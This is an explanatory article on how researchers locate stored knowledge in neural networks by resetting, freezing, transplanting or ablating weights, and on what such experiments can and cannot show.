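# Freezing, resetting and transplanting parts of a neural network to find where its knowledge is stored

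## Background: the parts of a network and four meanings of "stored here"

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to bring the network's output on example data closer to the right answer. Everything a trained network can do, such as recognising a handwritten digit or naming the capital of Peru, depends on the resulting values. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, and nothing marks which ones matter for a particular fact or skill.

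One way to find where a network stores its knowledge is to change some of its weights and observe the effect. Researchers reset one part of a trained network to its state before training, freeze one part while the rest learns, or copy one part into another network. Papers that do this tend to conclude that some piece of knowledge "is stored in" or "lives in" certain layers. This can mean that the network fails without those layers, that those layers are enough to carry the knowledge into another network, that those layers could have learned it by themselves, or that the knowledge is there and nowhere else. Only the last meaning implies that wiping those layers would delete the knowledge, and it is the hardest to establish.

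### Weights, layers and the residual stream

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and the bias. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and a deep network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer below.

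Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream does no processing of its own, but layers communicate by reading from it and writing to it.

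*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at that position, $a$ is what the attention sublayer adds and $f$ is what the feed-forward sublayer adds. The feed-forward sublayer usually goes by the name MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps that do not matter here.)

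Attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from them and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are completely separable, so some experiments on where knowledge is stored treat the two pairs of matrices separately. The MLP transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. It typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has numbers, so a large share of a transformer's weights are in the MLPs.

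A component is any part of a network whose weights an experimenter can handle separately, such as a layer, a head, an MLP, a single matrix or one neuron. The additive structure makes components easy to experiment on, because removing one term from the sum doesn't change what earlier components wrote. Later components then read an altered stream, however, and may respond differently. If the missing term is attention, these include the MLP of the same layer. The additive structure also makes it harder to locate a fact, because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A layer near the bottom can therefore produce a signal that has no visible effect until a layer near the top picks it up, so a fact may enter the stream far from where it starts to affect the answer.

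### Two sets of weights and a mask

A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights, saved at one moment during training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) numbers its checkpoints from 0, the random weights before any training, up to the finished model. A model can also be trained further on new material. The model before this further training is called the base model, and the model after it is called the fine-tuned model. A company might fine-tune a general base model to follow instructions, and a researcher might fine-tune it on a thousand invented facts to find out where the network stores them.

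Two checkpoints of the same architecture have exactly the same list of weights, with different values. So it is possible to build a hybrid model that takes some values from one and the rest from the other. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, wrote this down for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, state it for any two models A and B, which is the more useful form. A mask $\gamma$ assigns 0 or 1 to every weight, and the hybrid is

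$$\theta_i = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{A} & \text{if } \gamma_i = 0 \\ \theta_i^{B} & \text{if } \gamma_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

Nief and colleagues also let the mask change from token to token, but a fixed mask is enough to define most interventions in this field.

Let A be a model without the behaviour of interest and B a model that has it. Resetting returns a component of a trained network to the exact weights it had before training, so A is checkpoint 0 and the mask is 0 on the component and 1 everywhere else. Rewinding uses the same mask but takes A from a later checkpoint of the same training run, which undoes only what the component learned since then. Re-randomizing replaces the component's weights with fresh random numbers that, unlike the initial weights, were never part of the network during training. Zhang and colleagues found layers that tolerate resetting but not re-randomizing. A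 transplant uses the opposite mask, 1 on the component and 0 everywhere else, to put the component's trained weights into a model that lacks the behaviour. Other terms in the literature include grafting, merging and patching weights.

Freezing does not fit the formula because it takes place during training, when the experimenter keeps a component's weights fixed and trains the others. Ablation does not fit it either, because it changes no weights. It disables a component by setting its output to zero or to an average.

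### Why changing weights differs from changing activations

Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations, the numbers that components output as the network processes a text, change with each input. Many localization experiments intervene on activations, mostly by a technique called activation patching, and readers can easily mistake their results for results about weights.

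Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with landmarks. The experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, say an MLP. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that MLP's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the MLP's output carried information about which landmark the sentence named. This doesn't show whether the MLP's own weights helped produce that information.

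Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the model is run on random words with the neuron's output patched in from the "Nobel Peace" run, it predicts "Prize" again, so the neuron looks sufficient. But the neuron produced that output using the information the head had copied, so the patch includes the head's contribution too. They call it a crucial intuition that a patched component has received clean versions of everything below it.

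We can do the same thing with weights. If we copy only the neuron's weights into a model that has neither part of the circuit, and that model reads "Nobel Peace", no head copies "Nobel" across, so the neuron receives only "Peace" and nothing happens. If the receiving model already has a head that copies the previous token, as models commonly do, the neuron's weights suffice. Both results are correct, and they show that "sufficient" always means sufficient in a particular recipient.

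Nief and colleagues argue that activation patching overwrites all the information flowing into the patched spot, so it cannot distinguish a component that extracts a fact from one that passes along a fact extracted earlier. There is some evidence that this distinction matters in real models. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared activation patching with transplanting weights in a small Llama model that had to obey an instruction to answer in capital letters. Activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating a few of them did sharp damage, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little, as one would expect if they were passing information along. Transplanting weights instead picked out mainly neurons in early layers.

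Working on weights does not fully solve the problem. Resetting the head in the Nobel circuit makes "Prize" disappear, although the head stores nothing about prizes and would copy any other word just as well. The output depends on components that relay information as much as on those that store it, so disabling either kind, by any method, removes it. The real advantage of working on weights is in transplants, because a transplanted component has to work with whatever input the recipient supplies. A successful transplant is informative, but a failed one may only mean that the component's weights fit an input format that the recipient does not produce.

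### Necessary, sufficient, able to learn, or the only place

A necessity claim is that a particular trained network fails at the behaviour when the component's learned weights are removed. Resetting, rewinding and re-randomizing all test this directly, with no retraining afterwards, though each defines removal slightly differently.

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if transplanting its learned weights into a model without the behaviour makes the behaviour appear. For a fixed pair of models A and B, resetting a component uses the same mask as transplanting everything except that component, so both give the same hybrid. Finding that a component is necessary therefore means that the rest of the network, taken together, is not sufficient, but it doesn't establish whether the component would be sufficient alone. In practice the two tests also use different pairs of models, since a reset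 usually returns the component to random weights, while a transplant usually goes into a base model that can already produce English.

Learnability means that a component could acquire a behaviour through training. To test for it, the experimenter freezes everything else, trains the network, and checks whether it picks up the behaviour. Success shows that the component has the capacity for the behaviour, but not that ordinary training, which can change all the weights, would put it there. Panigrahi and colleagues showed that it may not. A known shortcut in fine-tuning is to train only the biases, about 0.1% of a model's weights. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a model trained this way scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for one with all its weights trained, so the biases can learn the task. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied the biases from the fully fine-tuned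 model into the base model, the hybrid did poorly, which shows that full fine-tuning had not reached its score through the biases alone.

In the strict sense, "stored here" means that the information is in this component and nowhere else, so removing the component leaves nothing to recover. Evidence about the component alone can't show that the rest of the network lacks the information. The experimenter has to remove the component and then try to recover the knowledge, for instance with a relearning test, which involves training the damaged model briefly on the lost material or something related and measuring how much returns and how fast. Even if nothing returns, a more thorough attempt might still recover it.

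A component that stores a fact in this sense is necessary for the behaviour that depends on the fact, because removing the component removes the only copy. It may not be sufficient, because other components may have to read the fact out, and transplanting the component into a network without them would not transfer the behaviour.

### An example with two weights

A network small enough to work out by hand shows that the four claims are not equivalent. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs their sum, and gets its task right when the sum reaches some threshold. Both weights start at 0. They affect the sum equally, so training raises them by equal amounts and stops when each reaches 0.6 and the sum is 1.2.

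A sum that has to exceed a threshold is a fair simplification of a language model. The residual stream is a sum of what the components write to it, and the model gives the right next word when that word scores higher than its rivals. Heimersheim and Nanda argue for measuring a component's effect by the difference between two such scores, because each component mostly adds or subtracts some amount.

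Here is what the interventions do, for a threshold of 0.5 and for a threshold of 1.0.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| None (trained network) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | right | right |
| Reset $a$, or transplant $b$ into the untrained network | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | right | wrong |
| Reset $b$, or transplant $a$ into the untrained network | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | right | wrong |
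| Reset both | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| Freeze $a$ at 0 and train $b$ until the task succeeds | 0 | 0.5 or 1.0 | 0.5 or 1.0 | right | right |

With the threshold at 0.5, resetting either $a$ or $b$ alone does no harm, so neither weight is necessary. Resetting both destroys the behaviour. Transplanting either one into the untrained network produces the behaviour, so each weight is sufficient. A researcher who tested only for necessity, one weight at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

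With the threshold at 1.0, the results are reversed. Resetting either weight breaks the network, so each is necessary. Transplanting either one gives only 0.6, so neither is sufficient. Yet if the experimenter freezes $a$ at 0 from the start of training, $b$ rises to 1.0 and solves the task. So $b$ can learn the behaviour alone, even though its value after ordinary training is too small to produce the behaviour alone. The biases studied by Panigrahi and colleagues behave in the same way. A component trained alone ends up with different weights from one trained alongside others, because the others can do part of the task.

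The two cases differ only in the pass mark. The trained weights are the same, and each contributes 0.6 in both. Whether a weight counts as "necessary" or "sufficient" therefore depends as much on the pass mark, set by the experimenter or the task, as on the weight itself. An experimenter who recorded the sum instead would see it drop from 1.2 to 0.6 when either weight was reset alone, and would conclude at either threshold that $a$ and $b$ each contribute half. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy for this reason, at least during exploratory work. Such measures can make an important contributor look irrelevant because removing it does not cross a threshold, or make one contributor among many look like the only one because it pushes the total over.

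The same two cases appear in their guide as logic gates. With the threshold at 1.0, the network needs $a$ AND $b$, and finding both requires breaking components. With the threshold at 0.5, it needs $a$ OR $b$, and finding both requires restoring them. Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either one had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so by the usual test (would it have happened anyway?) neither rock broke it. Mueller argues that experiments that remove one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, and that only testing all combinations is sure to find everything. That is impractical because a transformer with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP sublayers, which gives about 18 billion billion possible masks.

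It is less clear how often real networks are in this position. Mueller grants that, at the time of writing, nobody had demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks are more often additive, so each one leaves a measurable trace. A related and well-documented effect is that some attention heads act as backups and do more when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the loss, so the head under test seemed to matter less than a third as much as it did. A result from the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues closely parallels the threshold of 0.5. In a network of 152 layers, they could reset many of the layers one at a time with almost no loss in performance, but performance was poor when they reset all those layers together.

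### What is left after a deletion

Suppose someone wants the two-weight network to lose its ability. They have shown that $a$ is necessary when the threshold is 1.0, so they delete it. The sum drops to 0.6, the network fails, and by any test of its behaviour the knowledge is gone.

But $b$ is still 0.6, so the network needs only 0.4 more to recover the behaviour, whereas an untrained network needs the full 1.0. If training moves only $b$, by 0.1 per step, recovery takes four steps, compared with ten from scratch. If both weights can move at that rate, it takes two steps compared with five, which is the same ratio. So $a$ was necessary for the behaviour, but the claim that the behaviour was stored in $a$ was false, because deleting $a$ left the network 60% of the way from zero to the threshold.

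Something similar seems to happen when developers try to make language models forget. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that an attack could recover at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method it tested on knowledge from pretraining.

The storage claim would be true of the two-weight network if $b$ were frozen at 0 during the original training, so that only $a$ changed and ended at 1.2. Then $a$ would be necessary and sufficient at either threshold, and deleting it would leave a network that has to start again from zero. This network differs from the ordinary one only in how it was trained. In the ordinary network, deleting either weight alone was incomplete, so a complete deletion had to remove both.

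Retraining has to be compared with training from scratch, because an untrained network also reaches 1.0 if it is trained long enough. The return of a behaviour after retraining is therefore little evidence by itself that the network still stored it. Stronger evidence is that the behaviour returns sooner than it appears in a network that never had it, or that the network recovers something the retraining did not contain.

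Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, designed an experiment around that last possibility. They trained a small transformer with 25 million weights on sequences of random tokens. Because the sequences have no pattern, a model can reproduce them only by memorizing them, and learning some doesn't help it predict the others. After training, they wiped either the MLPs, the query and key matrices, or the value and output matrices throughout the network. Then they retrained the whole network on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the other nine tenths. If the model could again reproduce any of the sequences it was tested on, the information must have survived in the parts they had not wiped.

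Neither necessity nor learnability can show where this network's memory is stored. Removing any one of the three kinds of component destroyed both the memory and a second skill, searching through a graph, so all three are necessary. Each kind can also learn new random sequences when the others are frozen. The MLPs learned 2.80 bits per trainable weight, the value and output matrices 2.30, and the query and key matrices 1.54.

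The recovery test did tell them apart. When the number of sequences was small, 42% of the memory not used in retraining returned after the query and key matrices were wiped, and 35% returned after the value and output matrices were wiped. After the MLPs were wiped, 0.00% returned. Peng and colleagues infer that the MLPs held the sequences and that attention provided access to them, since a few examples can restore access but not the contents. In their network, any test of behaviour would have suggested that resetting the attention matrices had deleted the memory, even though a good part of it remained in the MLPs.

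The inference is plausible but not certain. The MLPs contain 15.7 million of the 25 million weights and each pair of attention matrices only 4.2 million, so wiping the MLPs removes much more of the network, and zero recovery might also mean that a tenth of the data was too little to repair the damage. The contrast also weakens quickly as the number of sequences grows. Recovery after wiping attention matrices fell to between 3% and 5% even when the MLPs could still hold all the sequences. However, once there were more sequences than the MLPs could hold, recovery after wiping the MLPs rose slightly, to 0.26% at the heaviest load. Damage alone would not cause a rise. Peng and colleagues think that the attention matrices begin to store sequences when the MLPs are full. If so, where the sequences are stored depends on how many there are, even in one architecture on one task.

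## Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Zhang and colleagues introduced the practice of resetting single layers in 2019, for networks that classify images. They trained each network for 100 passes through its data and saved a checkpoint after every pass. Then they reset each layer of the finished network in turn and measured the error on images the network had not trained on. They repeated the test with rewinding and re-randomizing.

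They did not retrain the network after the replacement, and retraining can hide the damage. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes a version with retraining that used BERT, a 12-layer language model. Re-randomizing a single layer before fine-tuning the model on a language task had little effect on the final score, except for the first layer on one of the three tasks.

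The simplest network that Zhang and colleagues tested had three layers of 256 neurons and a final layer that scored the ten possible answers. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Re-randomizing any of its four layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer also greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting any one of the other three had almost no effect.

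This result is strange because the starting weights contain no information about digits. The network can classify digits without whatever an upper layer learned in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first layer does the essential processing in a network this large, and that the layers above it only need to mix its output at random.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" if replacing its weights makes a negligible difference to performance, and "critical" otherwise. The label depends on which weights are substituted, so the upper layers of the digit network are ambient when reset but critical when re-randomized. They set no numerical threshold because the two groups were far apart in their experiments. In the 2022 journal version, they renamed ambient layers "robust".

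### Which layers are critical

VGG networks, an older design of larger image classifiers that simply stacks layers, have more critical layers than the digit network, but these are still at the bottom. ResNets are built from blocks that add their output to their input, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. These blocks are grouped into several stages. Critical blocks occur throughout the network because each stage behaves like a small network, with its own critical blocks at the bottom. Many of the other blocks can even be re-randomized with little harm, probably because the addition carries the input past the damaged block, whose own contribution is small by comparison.

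Whether a layer is critical also depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. When Zhang and colleagues widened the digit network, resetting its upper layers did less harm. Widening helped less on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs. In the smaller ResNets, many blocks were harmless to reset after training on CIFAR10 but sensitive to resetting after training on ImageNet, which is much harder still.

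Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, found a similar result in networks that control simulated robot arms. Resetting the later layers to their weights from a few passes into training did little harm to performance. For networks trained with randomly changing colours and textures, which made the task harder, those weights had to come from later in training.

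How far a layer's weights move during training is an unreliable guide to whether the layer is ambient. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. In the digit network, neither the average movement nor the largest single movement matched the pattern of sensitivity. In a 16-layer VGG network the average movement did match it, but the upper layers, which were safe to reset, contained some large individual changes. In a 50-layer ResNet the relation was weak, and it became less clear when they added two standard training techniques. Distance reflects only the size of the changes, and the output may depend heavily on some changes and hardly at all on others.

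A full reset also treats a layer that needs all of its training in the same way as one that needs a little. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) describes a graded alternative, which moves a component only part of the way back:

$$\theta^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{0} + \alpha\,\theta^{f}$$

Here $\theta^0$ is the component's starting weights, $\theta^f$ is its final weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the component is fully reset. The experimenter looks for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the network still performs well. If the network performs well at $\alpha = 0.2$ but fails at $\alpha = 0$, the component would count as critical under a full reset, even though the network can do without most of the change that training made to it.

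### Resetting several layers together

Resetting several layers together often harms a network even when resetting any one of them does not. This happened with the 152-layer ResNet mentioned earlier and with a slightly deeper version of the digit network. Zhang and colleagues could safely reset any one of the deeper digit network's upper layers, but resetting all of them at once ruined it. Resetting every other layer did much less damage, and by choosing the layers well they could reset about half the network.

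They also built networks in which the same layers were never trained. In one version, they froze all the residual blocks except the first in each stage at their random starting weights and trained the rest. In another, they left those blocks out. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified. The column for single resets is an average over the blocks.

| Training data | Network | Ordinary training | One block reset afterwards | Blocks frozen throughout training | Blocks left out |
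|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On CIFAR10, freezing most of the blocks in the 152-layer network at their starting weights raised the error by only 0.63 percentage points, but resetting the same blocks together after ordinary training gave poor performance. The blocks have random weights in both cases, so the difference must come from the rest of the network. The other layers learned to work with random blocks only when those blocks were frozen during training. The failed joint reset is good evidence that this network relies on what those blocks learned, but it doesn't show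 that the task requires training them.

The last column has the same figure for all three depths because the networks differ only in how many of these blocks they have. On CIFAR10, the much smaller network that remains without the blocks does nearly as well as the full one. On ImageNet, it does far worse than the two deeper networks with frozen blocks, so untrained random blocks can be useful there. The 50-layer network is an exception, because its error was higher with frozen blocks than without them.

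### Lost knowledge or mismatched parts

When resetting a layer harms the network's performance, the layer may have learned something the network needs, or the later layers may be failing only because the reset changed their input.

The digit network shows how large this second effect can be. Resetting an upper layer does almost no harm, while re-randomizing it reduces the network to guessing. Both delete everything the layer learned and replace it with random numbers of the same kind, so lost knowledge can't explain the difference. The other layers developed alongside the original random numbers, and a fresh set doesn't fit them. Accuracy can therefore fall to chance after a layer is re-randomized even if that layer learned nothing important. The same doubt applies to a later study of reasoning that destroyed whole modules of a language model.

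Rewinding, which other researchers have since used to look for memorized examples, provides further evidence. In some ResNets trained with the two extra techniques, Zhang and colleagues found that rewinding many of the layers to checkpoint 1 did more harm than rewinding them to checkpoint 0, even though the layers at checkpoint 1 had already been trained on the data once. On CIFAR10, some of these layers were further from their starting weights after that first pass than at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training makes large changes which later training partly reverses. If so, the weights from checkpoint 1 contain more information about the images than the starting weights do, but fit the finished network less well.

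### Other components can compensate

Mismatch makes a component look more important than it is, whereas backup heads make a head look less important because they do more when it fails. This is an example of what researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention or MLP sublayer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt.

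One study compared two measures of a component's importance: its direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score falls when the component is disabled. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, because later components also lose the benefit of the disabled component's output. Disabling the attention in layer 18, for example, made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally push the preferred answer's score down also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

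In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

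Part of self-repair is simple arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed it served a purpose. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains has more influence on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as rough. Another part comes from components that suppress a signal only while it is present. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small on sentences where it has to name the person who receives something. Three heads copy the name to the output. When the experimenters disabled them, two later heads that normally counteract such copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

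This compensation happens within a single run of the model and involves no learning, so a reset should trigger it just as ablation does, although these experiments used only ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect, and suggest that more important components may be better protected. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for the main components of a circuit, because components differ so much in importance that a partial underestimate rarely changes which ones stand out, though it can lead to mistakes about borderline cases.

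### Zeroing and averaging instead of resetting

Resetting a layer requires its weights from before training, which few developers of large language models publish. Most experiments on these models therefore use ablation, by zeroing or averaging. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* points out that a transformer's starting weights are random numbers centred on zero, so resetting is a looser form of setting the weights to zero. In a residual network, zeroing a component removes its term from the sum, whereas resetting leaves a random term in its place.

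Averaging keeps the part of the output that is the same on every input. Dai and colleagues tested whether their robot controllers used their memory of earlier moments by holding that memory constant. If they had held it at zero, a controller might have failed only because it relied on a fixed nonzero value. They held it at its average instead, so that a failure would mean that the changing contents of the memory mattered.

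In language models, zeroing a component's output also affects the step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, on the tokens where it mattered most, zeroing always reduced the divisor, while substituting the head's output from other text reduced it on about 91% of tokens. They advise against zeroing because it disturbs the size of the residual stream most. Replacing the output with its average is also biased, because it keeps whatever the component contributes to every input.

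### Components whose removal harms or helps one task

Experiments that remove whole layers from language models have given conflicting results about the first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that in SmolLM2-135M, a very small model with 30 layers, removing the first layer had no measurable effect, while removing the twelfth increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 63,419%. The paper calls the twelfth layer the "model brain", but the experiment can't distinguish a layer that does the reasoning from one whose output every later layer needs in a particular form.

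Damage limited to one task is more informative, because general breakdown can't explain it. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads whose removal causes such damage in six models. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model with 1,024 heads, they switched off about 20 heads at random, measured accuracy on maths problems, and repeated this 100 times with different heads. They then used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed. In one run, zeroing the top five heads reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 78.5% to 30.1%, with one head accounting for 28 points of the drop. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by only 1.1 points.

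In the controls, zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy on the same problems by about 6 points, and averaging the outputs of the chosen heads lowered it by 36, almost as much as the 41 from zeroing them (averaged over several runs). A few heads near the bottom of the network looked vital for maths but turned out to be vital for nearly everything. On the maths tests alone, one of these would have looked like the most important maths head in the model, but zeroing it cut maths accuracy by 81 points and general accuracy by 38, and the model began to repeat itself.

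The search tends to miss both heads in a pair that can stand in for each other, because it treats the effects of removing different heads as additive and rarely switches off any given pair together.

Even the heads that pass these controls may not store any mathematics. Bair and colleagues note that earlier research had identified the two most important heads and found that one mainly reads the first number in a sum and the other reads the second. Removing them would then deprive the model of the numbers it has to add, whether or not its ability to add was intact. Bair and colleagues describe their heads as "necessary, but not sufficient". The model performed badly when they kept the task's own heads and removed most of the others.

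Removing heads can also improve a model's performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested three models of about 3 billion weights on arithmetic, programming and two language tests. For each model and task, they zeroed each head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of them. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains were between 1.3 and 6.3 points.

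Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a small, exactly solvable model. Two tasks share an input feature. The best weight for that feature is 0 on task A and $a$ on task B. Training on both tasks gives it a weight of $a/2$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each. The researchers prove that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one of three heads, chosen at random. The shared feature has a 4/9 chance of ending up in a head that carries neither of the two features on which the tasks don't conflict. Removing that head changes the shared feature's weight from $a/2$ to 0, so the error on task A disappears and the error on task B quadruples to $a^2$.

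Whether this happens in real language models is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues say that their theory doesn't identify the cause of the gains they measured, and their main results give accuracy only on the task each set of heads was chosen for, so they don't show whether accuracy fell on other tasks. But the gains do undermine the common inference that a layer has no effect on a task if resetting it leaves accuracy unchanged. The layer could contain some heads that help the task and others that hinder it, and the effects of resetting them could cancel out.

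### What a reset supports

If resetting a component destroys a behaviour, that is evidence that the component is necessary for the behaviour, but only in that trained network and with those replacement weights. The evidence is stronger if zeroing and averaging give the same result, if the network can still do other tasks, and if resetting random components of the same size does less harm. These checks make it less likely that the behaviour was lost because the reset weights didn't fit the rest of the network, or because the whole network broke down. Even then, the component may only relay information stored elsewhere.

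If resetting a component doesn't reduce performance, this shows only that the network can perform the task without that component's learned weights while everything else is intact. The component may still hold a second copy of the information, or do work that later components take over when it is reset. Testing for this requires resetting components in groups.

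## Retraining one layer without the memorized examples

Resetting a layer can leave it mismatched with the rest of the network. Retraining fixes the mismatch, but it could also teach the layer the missing knowledge again. Peng and colleagues avoided this by leaving that knowledge out of the retraining data.

The test requires knowledge that the network can't work out from other data, and wrong labels are a convenient way to provide it. If a photograph of a frog is labeled "truck", the network can learn that answer only by memorizing the example, because the label contradicts everything else it learns about frogs. Researchers change some labels at random, train the network until it reproduces the wrong labels, and then look for the layers responsible.

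### The case for the last layers

For some years, the usual view was that networks store memorized examples in their last few layers. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) still calls this a reasonable inference. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data with randomly shuffled labels (half of the labels in several runs). At each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes. Even after the networks had memorized the shuffled labels, the early layers still grouped those images by what they showed. The grouping switched abruptly to the wrong labels in the layers near the output.

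Researchers rewound the last convolutional layer of a 16-layer VGG network to a checkpoint from before most of the memorization. The resulting hybrid was more than 90% as accurate on new images as the best checkpoint of the run.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, reached the same view by comparing activations. After each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. In a network trained with 40% random labels, the votes in early layers put mislabeled images in their true class, and the votes switched to the assigned label only in later layers. They describe the pattern as "early layers generalize while later layers memorize".

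Both sets of measurements show where the wrong label can be detected, which may not be where the network stores it. The rewinding result is stronger evidence because rewinding changes the weights, but its main measure was accuracy on new images. Rewinding the last convolutional layer would also improve that accuracy if the layer merely passed on wrong labels stored in earlier layers.

### Rewinding and retraining single layers

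Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the belief in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They changed 10% of the training labels to a random incorrect class in MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Then they trained two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer.

The first experiment was to rewind single layers to earlier checkpoints and measure how often the network still gave the wrong labels it had memorized. On CIFAR10, the network had given fewer than 20% of these labels until the 30th pass through the training data. If the last layers did the memorizing, rewinding one of them to a checkpoint before that pass should have removed most of the wrong labels, but it had little effect. Which layers were critical depended on the architecture and the dataset. In the larger ResNet, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR10 and the fourth on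 MNIST. The layers that were critical for mislabeled images were also critical for correctly labeled ones, so rewinding them may simply have damaged the network in general.

Maini and colleagues then reset one layer of the smaller ResNet to its starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 passes on only the correctly labeled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly 100% of the wrong labels, such as calling the frog a truck.

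### What recovery and failure show

When the network again predicts the wrong labels after the layer is retrained, that information must have come from the frozen layers. The retrained layer started from random weights, and its training data contained none of the mislabeled images. Guessing can't explain the result either, because with ten classes a random incorrect answer matches the assigned one only about one time in nine. Maini and colleagues did let the network update the running averages it uses to rescale activations, but those also came from clean images.

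Recovery therefore shows that the layer was redundant for memorization, which rules out the claim that the information was stored there alone. The layer may still have held a second copy. It may also have been necessary in the sense used earlier, if the network fails immediately after the reset and recovers only once retraining has restored the layer's fit with the rest of the network. Two layers may each be redundant alone but not together, like the two weights in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5.

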